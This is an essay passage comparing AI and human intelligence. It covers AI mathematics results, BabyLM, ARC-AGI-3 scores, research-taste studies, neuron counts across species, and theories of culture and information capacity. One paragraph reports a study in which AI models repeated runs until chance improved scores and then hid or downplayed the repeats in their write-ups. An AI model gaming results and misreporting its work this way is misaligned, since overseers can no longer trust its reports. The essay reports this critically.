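also wrote that they made very little progress on the central questions of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Leech and colleagues cite an opinion that the Riemann result contained little that was original. The Riemann paper does prove a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with certain properties, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Most of these judgments came within days or weeks of the release. Gowers had observed that experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then found the approach less novel on a closer look.

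### Where the judgment came from

The October model's solutions took little compute, which shows that it was good at choosing what to try, but not how it became good at it. In the formula for repeated attempts, training had raised the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and developers can raise that chance with more training compute, better methods or both. Reinforcement learning is itself trial and error on a huge scale, so a model could solve a new problem in a few million tokens because it had already used trillions in practice. Some of the brute force would then have taken place during training, much as a Go program plays millions of practice games before a match.

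Outsiders can't measure how much brute force contributed to the September and October results because OpenAI has not released the model that produced them. The company says it had been training the model since August 28 and describes the model's improvement by September 1 as a "step change". An improvement that fast could come from a new training method, a much larger training run or the base model, and OpenAI has not said which. Its published account fits both the strong form of the scale view and the main rival views.

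Some evidence suggests that the quality of the model mattered more than the number of attempts. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist who also wrote for Proofs and Prompts, had tried many times to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F using ChatGPT, and failed. OpenAI's internal model answered it. Wu supposed that the attempts had lacked either the newest model or enough tokens, and one person's experience can't show which was missing. But an average October result cost no more than a determined user could afford, so a shortage of tokens is the less likely explanation. The public models are also easy to use on such problems. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the usual procedure as pasting in the statement of an open problem, adding a few words of encouragement and waiting an hour or two.

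## What do people still learn or judge better, and with less data?

Language models like the ones that solved the mathematical problems of 2026 train on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, but a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. This is one of the main objections to the strong form of the scale view, because a child who learns from so few words must be relying on something besides data.

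### A child's words and a model's

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, has researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Its organizers put that at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The leading laboratories keep their totals secret, but Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 27 trillion words. That is between 300,000 and 1.1 million times as many words as a child hears by age 12.

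The corrected Chinchilla formula can roughly estimate how well a language model would learn through ordinary training on as many words as a child encounters. For 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, it predicts a loss of about 4, however large the network. At that loss, the model would typically give the right token a probability of 2%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. The formula comes from runs with at least 5 billion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation.

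Entrants in the BabyLM contest look for better ways to train language models on limited data. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), they may use at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and may go through them at most ten times, but there is no limit on computation. The contest therefore separates the effects of data and compute, which we can't do from the history of the largest models. The organizers report that the winners of the first round outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many of the tests concern grammar. One of them, BLiMP, checks whether the model gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training program changed which words it hid as learning went on.

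In the 2024 round, the organizers also found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher. More computation helps even when the number of words is fixed, which supports the weak form of the scale view. But the best entries had also changed the network, the training task or the choice of text.

The contest suggests that a network can learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, and that most of the trillions of words used to train larger models teach other things. Qwen3's training text covers law and chemistry in over a hundred languages, which is more than any twelve-year-old knows, so the ratio of 300,000 to 1 overstates the child's advantage. The child still has an advantage, because a twelve-year-old can also hold a conversation, follow a story and play a trick on a sibling. The organizers have been widening the tests to cover more than grammar.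 *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the current tests, which include keeping track of objects as they move in a story and learning words in the same order as children do.

### What evolution and the senses supply

One reply is that the child doesn't start from nothing, since evolution prepared the brain over hundreds of millions of years. But the size of the human genome limits what this preparation can consist of. The genome has about 3 billion letters, at two bits each, which makes 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much. The genome therefore can't hold anything like the contents of a trained network. It can hold a wiring plan, some learning rules and a few starting biases, which are the equivalent of a network's architecture and training procedure.

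This reply explains how a child could learn from few words, but it gives little support to the strong form of the scale view, because it attributes the child's efficiency to good design. A defender can fairly answer that evolution found the design through an enormous blind search. But once evolution had found it, every child could use it without repeating the search, much as every developer can now use the transformer.

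The other reply is that children also learn by seeing, touching and acting. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the text given to the largest models of the time. But most of this visual data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, and blind children become fluent speakers without sight. Adding pictures has not yet helped small models much. In BabyLM's 2024 track for text and images, no entry beat the organizers' baseline models.

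Acting may matter more than seeing for learning from little data. A child who drops a spoon over and over is choosing which data to collect, while a model in pre-training is trained on whatever text comes next. If that is the important difference, training models on more captioned pictures won't close the gap, but letting them try things and learn from the results might.

### Whose intelligence is in the text?

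Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that, because large models depend on human writing, people should stop thinking of them mainly as intelligent agents. They class these models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned. For example, a market price combines what millions of buyers and sellers know and want into one number, but people don't conclude that the market itself understands the goods being sold.

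On this account, scaling worked because each larger model learned from more of what people had written, and the intelligence in its answers belongs largely to those people. Some of the October mathematics fits this well. OpenAI's model used a trick somewhere unexpected, but the trick was Roman Sauer's.

Other evidence fits this view less well. Reinforcement learning trains models on their own attempts at problems, so part of what they know was never in anyone's text. The strange new code in the Unique Games proof is hard to describe as a summary of what people had written. People also get most of their knowledge from their culture, so learning from other people's work doesn't by itself show that a system lacks intelligence. Farrell and colleagues may be right about where a model's knowledge comes from, but that doesn't settle how far the model can go beyond it. To find out, researchers need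 tasks whose answers nobody has written down.

### Learning a game without instructions

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule and requires only basic ideas about objects and shapes. Two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

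For years the test looked like good evidence against scaling. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the history. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute force, trying combinations of handwritten operations. Language models with only pre-training did badly regardless of size, and still did in March 2026. The breakthroughs came late in 2024, from systems that adjusted their parameters during the test and from models that reasoned at length before answering. Scores rose faster on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

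ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few keys or a pointer, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. If a person took 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. A model that wins by trying everything therefore gets almost no credit.

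The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Still, the leading models scored only between 0.1% and 0.5% in the first results.

The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

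The two setups differ in what the model retains between turns. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out setups built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use. The adapted setup arguably allows a fairer comparison with human players, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

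On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't win by brute force. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

Scaled-up models now have some ability to learn unfamiliar games of this kind from a little experience, which a critic could still deny before 2026. A weaker criticism still holds, because larger pre-training runs alone did not solve even the first ARC test, and developers had to find ways to make models reason. Scores then rose quickly, but outsiders can't tell how much of the later rise came from more compute.

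The models may also have had relevant practice. The foundation suspects that developers trained them on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not, because Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC numbering of colors without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such practice harder but can't rule it out. In Chollet's formula, this practice counts as experience and lowers the intelligence value assigned to the model.

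Learning this way is also expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human players earned about $13 for each game they tried. A person keeps the skill after playing a game, but the model's parameters don't change, so what it worked out is lost unless someone saves its notes.

### What a score can hide

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by mechanisms unlike ours, and wants to borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals. One of her examples is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic.

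A horse named Clever Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans gave correct answers by reacting to small movements that people made without noticing as the taps reached the right number, so he depended on the questioner's knowledge.

Similarly, in early trials of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a "harness", a program researchers wrote around the model to guide its play. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the skill had evidently come from the people who wrote the program, which is why the foundation keeps such systems off its official list.

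A test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same games when it was allowed to keep its reasoning. Mitchell's criticism is therefore a reason to distrust low scores as well as high ones, and it doesn't particularly favor people over models.

### Choosing what to try

Gowers thought mathematicians had a better "nose" than machines for promising approaches. AI researchers call this "research taste", and in 2026 several groups tried to measure it.

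Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two AI models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen that technique, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier work. Fable's method achieved essentially nothing. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had probably read the original paper, still didn't fully match its result, so implementing the idea was also hard.

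This is the clearest recent case of people doing better, though the comparison is biased in their favor because Owen and Bye picked a published technique that had worked. Most teams that try to invent a training method don't produce one as good, and no human team attempted this task under the same conditions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' judgments of research proposals with those of AI safety researchers, using 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly. It estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 25 tries. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is small, but the results show no sign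 that models are improving.

People lost their lead when the task was to run experiments toward a measurable goal. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model or human expert under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer carried them out for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then compared how much of that time each needed to reach the same result:

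compute multiplier = expert's compute ÷ model's compute

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The comparison used the best human attempt at each problem, from 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and an attempt cost $282 instead of $9,123. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 in 2023.

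Most people and most of the better models combined known techniques, and the best model did so more efficiently. New ideas do not explain the win, because a language model that searched the literature found no newly invented component in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in the experts' submissions. The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Owen and Bye's models made a worse version of the same mistake.

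Studies in other fields differ on which part of research is hardest for models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with the papers researchers published in 2026. The models found the directions a field would take but rarely the concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. So people may not have a single faculty of taste that models lack.

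### Work that nobody can mark quickly

AI has done best where a computer can score each attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents benchmarks for faults such as deception and flattery in small models. The agents' best methods for reducing these faults beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents.

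In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since a program can score a proof or a piece of code far more easily than an expert can judge a business plan.

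People also still do better at everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

Todd (2026) replies in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that AI can be worse at something without improving at it more slowly. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest. TasteVal gives this view a little support, though the TASTE reruns are evidence against it. In TasteVal, when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the multipliers of an older and a newer Claude model both fell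 by roughly half. The newer model was still about nine times as efficient as the older one, so the progress between them had carried over to the messier task.

On open-ended tasks, researchers often have only human judgment to compare the models with. A model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose marks on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them, and *IdeaTaste* likewise rewards proposals for resembling what people went on to publish. To check whether the models had found good ideas that people had missed, *IdeaTaste* also had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. The experts could still be wrong about ideas that nobody has tried, and only running the experiments would show whether they are.

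## How far do brain size and speed explain human intelligence?

Most of the evidence so far has come from machines. To find out whether scale also explains human intelligence, researchers have compared people with other species and with one another.

Brain weight alone is a poor guide to differences in intelligence between species. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.4 kilograms, three times as much as a person's. Biologists have often corrected for body size with the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain weight divided by the weight expected for a mammal of its size. People have a quotient of about 7, far above other primates. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas but less cognitive ability.

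### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead of relying on brain size. Her team breaks up preserved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, spread evenly through the liquid. They stain the nuclei, count those in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the whole volume. They use a second stain, which marks a protein found in neurons, to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons. If the samples average 2 million nuclei per milliliter, the liquid fills 500 milliliters, and half the nuclei came from neurons, the tissue contained 500 million neurons.

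*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) concluded that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. About 19% of them are in the cortex, a share typical of other mammals, according to MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014).

Primates have an advantage because they pack neurons more tightly. In other mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so the number of neurons rises much more slowly than the weight. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, use formulas in which the number of cortical neurons grows as M^0.600 in hoofed mammals and whales and as M^0.933 in primates, where M is brain weight. A brain ten times as heavy therefore has about 4 times as many cortical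 neurons in the first group and 8.6 times as many in primates. They also list actual counts:

| Species | Brain weight | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

On this account, people have the most cortical neurons because they have the largest brains of any primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds the proportions of the human brain normal for a primate, and suggests that human ancestors escaped an energy limit that restricts brain size in other apes. Herculano-Houzel thinks they did it by cooking, which lets the body get more energy from food.

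The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the widely cited figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, shows that this figure is an average over four men's brains, and that the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. The same method gave an average of 67 billion for five elderly women. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure and stresses how hard it is to do such research on human brains after death.

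The cortex matters more to the theory, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that put its average neuron count at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. If the lowest figure were right, humans would have only slightly more cortical neurons than gorillas and orangutans, which have an estimated 8 to 9 billion. The primate formula also predicts 24.5 billion for a brain of human weight, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion counted. Herculano-Houzel's team gets a better match by using the weight of the cortex alone. The human brain can therefore fairly, but only loosely, be called a scaled-up primate brain.

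### Elephants, whales, crows and a small-brained relative

The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, so ranking intelligence by total neuron count would put elephants above people. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of the elephant's neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. They think the elephant may need so many there for specialized sensation and movement, and controlling the trunk is an obvious candidate. The cortex is important for planning and reasoning, and the elephant's has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. Neuron count can therefore explain why people are more intelligent than elephants only if cortical neurons are the ones that matter, but the cerebellum contributes to thought as well.

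Whales seemed to be a worse problem. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than any other mammal studied, including humans. The estimate came from stereology, in which researchers slice the brain, count cells at a sample of small sites and scale up. In the same year, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* used the brains of hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives, to predict that whales would have far fewer.

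Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested this on a minke whale, a species that stereology had estimated to have 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They found 3.2 billion, close to the 2.9 billion predicted by the formula for hoofed mammals. They attribute the older figure to thin sampling, since the earlier team had examined only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But thin sampling doesn't clearly explain why the old estimate was four times as high. If the sampled sites were representative, a count of 215 would have a random error of only about 7%, so something else probably biased the result.

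The new count comes from a single animal, and nobody has yet used the method on a pilot whale. The formula predicts that pilot whales have about 3 billion cortical neurons, which would put whales in the same range as elephants and monkeys. But if the figure of 37 billion is right, pilot whales have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people, and the number of neurons can't be the main explanation of human intelligence.

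Crows and their relatives fit the theory better. They solve problems that many mammals can't, with brains the size of a walnut or smaller. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (Ströckens et al., 2022) reports that songbirds and parrots can have twice as many neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, as primates with brains of similar size. A raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons in a brain of about 14 grams. This is good evidence that the number of neurons matters more than brain weight. But a simple count isn't enough, because a giraffe has more cortical neurons than a raven has pallial neurons, and nobody has shown that giraffes are more intelligent. The paper proposes that cognitive performance could depend on the number of neurons in associative areas, which combine information from different sources.

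Neuron counts also leave out differences between neurons. *Of mice and men* (2025) found that neurons in one region of the human cortex are less than a fifth as densely packed as in the same region in mice, but have many more branches and form more complex networks. Human brains may therefore benefit from the structure of their neurons as well as the number. They are unlikely to gain much from speed, since signals have farther to travel in a larger and less dense brain. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) argues that even among primates, the best-studied group, the evidence that neuron counts make an outstanding difference to cognition is ambiguous.

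The last hard case is *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct relative of ours that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago. It was about a meter tall and had a brain of about 420 milliliters, the size of a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists found stone tools alongside its bones. The primate formula predicts 7 to 8 billion cortical neurons for a brain that size, about as many as an orangutan has. If the species descended from the larger-brained *Homo erectus*, as some researchers believe, its brain shrank by more than half and it still made tools.

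This is awkward for any theory that ties tools to brain size, but simple stone flakes are a weak test of intelligence. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, notes that such tools appeared hundreds of thousands of years before brains began to expand. The braincase volumes of the 193 fossils in Weber's dataset average 454 milliliters for the early relatives who lived before or alongside the first members of our genus, 1,012 for early and middle *Homo*, and 1,443 for Neanderthals and modern humans. Growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, and the much more demanding two-sided hand axe followed about 300,000 to 400,000 years later. Brains grew and technology advanced over the long run, but that doesn't show which drove the other. Weber left out *Homo floresiensis* as a side branch, and including it hardly changed the trend,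 as expected when adding so few fossils to 193.

### What could more capacity do?

Neuron counts don't explain why having more neurons should lead to language or mathematics. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that evolution increased people's information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They say this increase made all the distinctively human abilities possible. They reject "silver bullet" theories, in which a single special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, made human thought distinctive.

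They draw three predictions from this. Other species should have some success at tasks once thought to be uniquely human, but should fall measurably behind people in very simple kinds of learning and memory. A small increase in capacity should also sometimes bring an entirely new ability.

For the first prediction, Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment with a puzzle box that had to be opened in stages. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only children, aged three and four, copied the three-stage ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this to mean that the longer sequence contained too much information for the other species. Lewis Dean and colleagues, who ran the experiment in 2012, attributed the children's success to the way they taught and imitated one another and shared their rewards. Children who received more of this help got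 further. The result fits both explanations, because a task with more stages demands more memory and also gives more opportunities for help.

A bonobo trained from infancy could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so it understood that word order matters. But it had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simpler grammar in some ways but more things to remember. This is modest evidence that the bonobo was limited by memory, since a lack of grammar would not explain the pattern.

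The evidence fits the second prediction well. In one task, an animal must pick the odd one out of three objects to get food. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds needed 96. In another task, macaques took 400 trials to learn to tell sequences apart, while people took 30. These tasks involve arbitrary objects, so a special talent for grammar or social life would not obviously help. But children know words such as "different", which may help them find the rule faster. The gap may therefore reflect language and schooling as well as inborn ability.

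Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate the third prediction with the pattern ABAB. The repetition appears only with the fourth item, so an animal that can hold only three items in mind can never discover it, however long it practises. They tested this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. A rule is useful only if it is shorter than the sequence, as "repeat AB 50 times" is shorter than a list of 100 letters. For sequences of up to four or five items, the model generally found no such rule, so even a perfect learner could only memorize them. With a slightly larger memory, the model began to find patterns.

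However, some animals can hold four or five items in memory. In one experiment, chimpanzees saw numerals flash on a screen and then touched their positions in order. With five numerals they performed within the human range, and with six they scored 65% while people scored 80%. The chimpanzees had practised for a year, and remembering where things were is easier than working out how they are related. Still, if reasoning with four items required only the ability to remember them, chimpanzees should be better at it than they are.

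Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers with very little memory. If the memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, the computer can recognize only "regular" patterns. It can check that As and Bs alternate, but not that a run of As is followed by an equally long run of Bs, because it would have to count them. Here more memory does bring a new ability, but the theorem applies only loosely to brains, because it separates computers with a fixed memory from those whose memory grows with the problem. Every brain has a limited memory, so people and monkeys both belong to the first group, although people can join the second by writing things down.

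### Is human reasoning different in kind?

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that there is a break between human and animal minds. In their view, other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only people can reason about relations between relations. For example, people can recognize that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how this one ability could affect many others, including understanding causes and other people's minds.

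Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the divide between humans and other animals is less sharp than it looks. Children under about five often fail such tasks too, and younger ones succeed if they learn a word for the relation. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" also succeeded, and some crows and monkeys have managed simple versions without tokens.

Penn and his co-authors doubted that experiments of this kind test reasoning about relations at all. Suppose an animal sees 16 identical shapes and has to choose between another set of identical shapes and a mixed set. It can choose correctly without the idea of sameness by matching the amount of variety, which is zero bits for 16 identical shapes and four bits for 16 different ones. To rule this out, researchers have to use relations that can't be detected from the objects' appearance, and animals have done much worse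 on those tasks.

Children's gradual development doesn't settle the matter either, because a special mechanism could also mature gradually. Cantlon and Piantadosi are not entirely clear about when children become able to reason about relations among four items. They cite research that puts it at age 11, but suggest elsewhere that it happens between three and five.

Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, reviewed the evidence on memory, tools, problem solving, social understanding and communication. They found no uniquely human trait that explains the gap between human and animal cognition by itself. People are unusually good in many areas, and each ability strengthens the others. Language, for instance, lets people compare their plans for the future. This pattern is compatible with greater capacity as the underlying cause but doesn't require it.

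### Learning from other people

Other theories focus on social abilities. The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasizes people's ability to cooperate and share intentions, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasizes their ability to learn from others. If these theories are right, young children should surpass apes in social skills before they surpass them in anything else.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans about 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33% and 36%.

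A general increase in capacity should have raised the children's scores on both kinds of task, so this is some of the best evidence against Cantlon and Piantadosi. Their best reply is that learning from others is unusually demanding, because the learner has to follow a demonstration at someone else's pace and can't try things out. The comparison was also uneven because human experimenters tested everyone, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The encyclopedia also describes a study in which social tolerance varied more between groups of chimpanzees than it supposedly does between species. But these objections would have to explain why there was a gap of nearly 40 percentage points in social tasks and no gap in physical ones.

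Other findings suggest that people's strength lies in learning from others rather than in inventing things alone. Laland and Seed report that children asked to make a hook by bending a wire don't outperform other skilled tool-using species until they are eight or nine, and a crow has solved the same task. Children also copy pointless steps that chimpanzees leave out, such as tapping a box before opening it. This copying is a sensible way to learn a recipe or a craft when nobody can say which steps matter.

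### Is culture a form of scale?

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich points to European explorers who were stranded in the Arctic or in Australia. Many couldn't find food or make suitable clothes in places where local people had lived comfortably for thousands of years. The explorers' brains were no smaller than the locals', but they lacked knowledge that no individual could have worked out in time. Henrich thinks the human brain tripled in size over the last two million years in response to the need to store such knowledge. If cooking supplied the energy for larger brains, as Herculano-Houzel suggests, then culture also helped make them possible, since people learn to cook from one another.

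Culture can grow in ways that resemble scaling. Henrich cites studies of Pacific islands that found more sophisticated fishing tools in larger populations. He also cites a burst of innovation in Britain after 1840, when cheap postage let far more people exchange letters. Large islands and industrializing countries differ from others in many ways, so these cases are only suggestive.

A simple model shows where numbers matter and where something else does. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction f of what it knows and adds an amount a of new knowledge. The stock of knowledge K stops growing when what people add equals what they lose:

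K = a / (1 − f)

If each generation adds an amount a of knowledge and passes on half of what it knows, the stock levels off at 2a. If it passes on 90%, the stock levels off at 10a, and at 99% it reaches 100a. Doubling the population might double a and therefore the stock, but reducing the loss in each generation from 10% to 1% multiplies the stock by ten. Accurate copying matters more than scale in this model, and a modest difference in copying could separate a species with a few customs from one with a civilization.

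The rival theories can then be seen as different accounts of what raised f. Cantlon and Piantadosi would credit memory, Tomasello cooperation, and Henrich an evolved talent for learning from others. Inventions raise f too. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (Bentz and Dutkiewicz, 2026) analyzes rows of crosses, dots and lines that people carved into tools and figurines in what is now southwestern Germany. The carvings statistically resemble the earliest clay tablets from Mesopotamia, made more than 30,000 years later. They were not writing, but they may be an early way of storing information outside the head.

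The people who carved those signs had brains about as large as ours but no algebra, so more neurons don't explain the advances since then. Some of the change comes from scale, because there are thousands of times more people and far more stored knowledge. Some comes from better design, such as the alphabet or the system of numerals that lets a ten-year-old do long division. Even counting seems to depend on such inventions. According to the encyclopedia, exact number concepts are unique to people but not universal among them, because they depend on having number words. Culture is therefore partly a form of scale, though of a society rather than a brain, and it also includes a great deal of design.

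### Larger and faster brains among people

If more neurons made humans smarter than other primates, people with larger brains might also be smarter than other people. On average, they do score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. About 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared) is therefore associated with brain volume. Pietschnig's team also found signs that researchers had been more likely to report strong correlations than weak ones.

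Gideon Nave and colleagues avoided that problem in 2019 by publishing their plan of analysis before examining data from 13,608 people in Britain. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence test scores, which means brain size accounted for less than 4% of the variation in scores. People whose brains are larger than 84% of other people's would average about 3 IQ points above the mean, but their individual scores would vary widely.

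Brain volume may not even be a good guide to the number of neurons. Among the five women whose neurons Lent's group counted, the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no sign that heavier brains have more neurons. The evidence from other animals is mixed on whether more neurons go with better performance. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that they did in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not in laboratory mice.

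Mental speed correlates with intelligence test scores about as strongly as brain volume does. In 2008 Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies with over 50,000 participants and found that people with higher scores tended to respond faster on simple tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.24. Studies that record brain activity can find a much stronger relationship. In 2017 Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues reported that the speed of the later stages of processing, measured by electrodes on the scalp, accounted for about 80% of the variation in general intelligence among 122 people.

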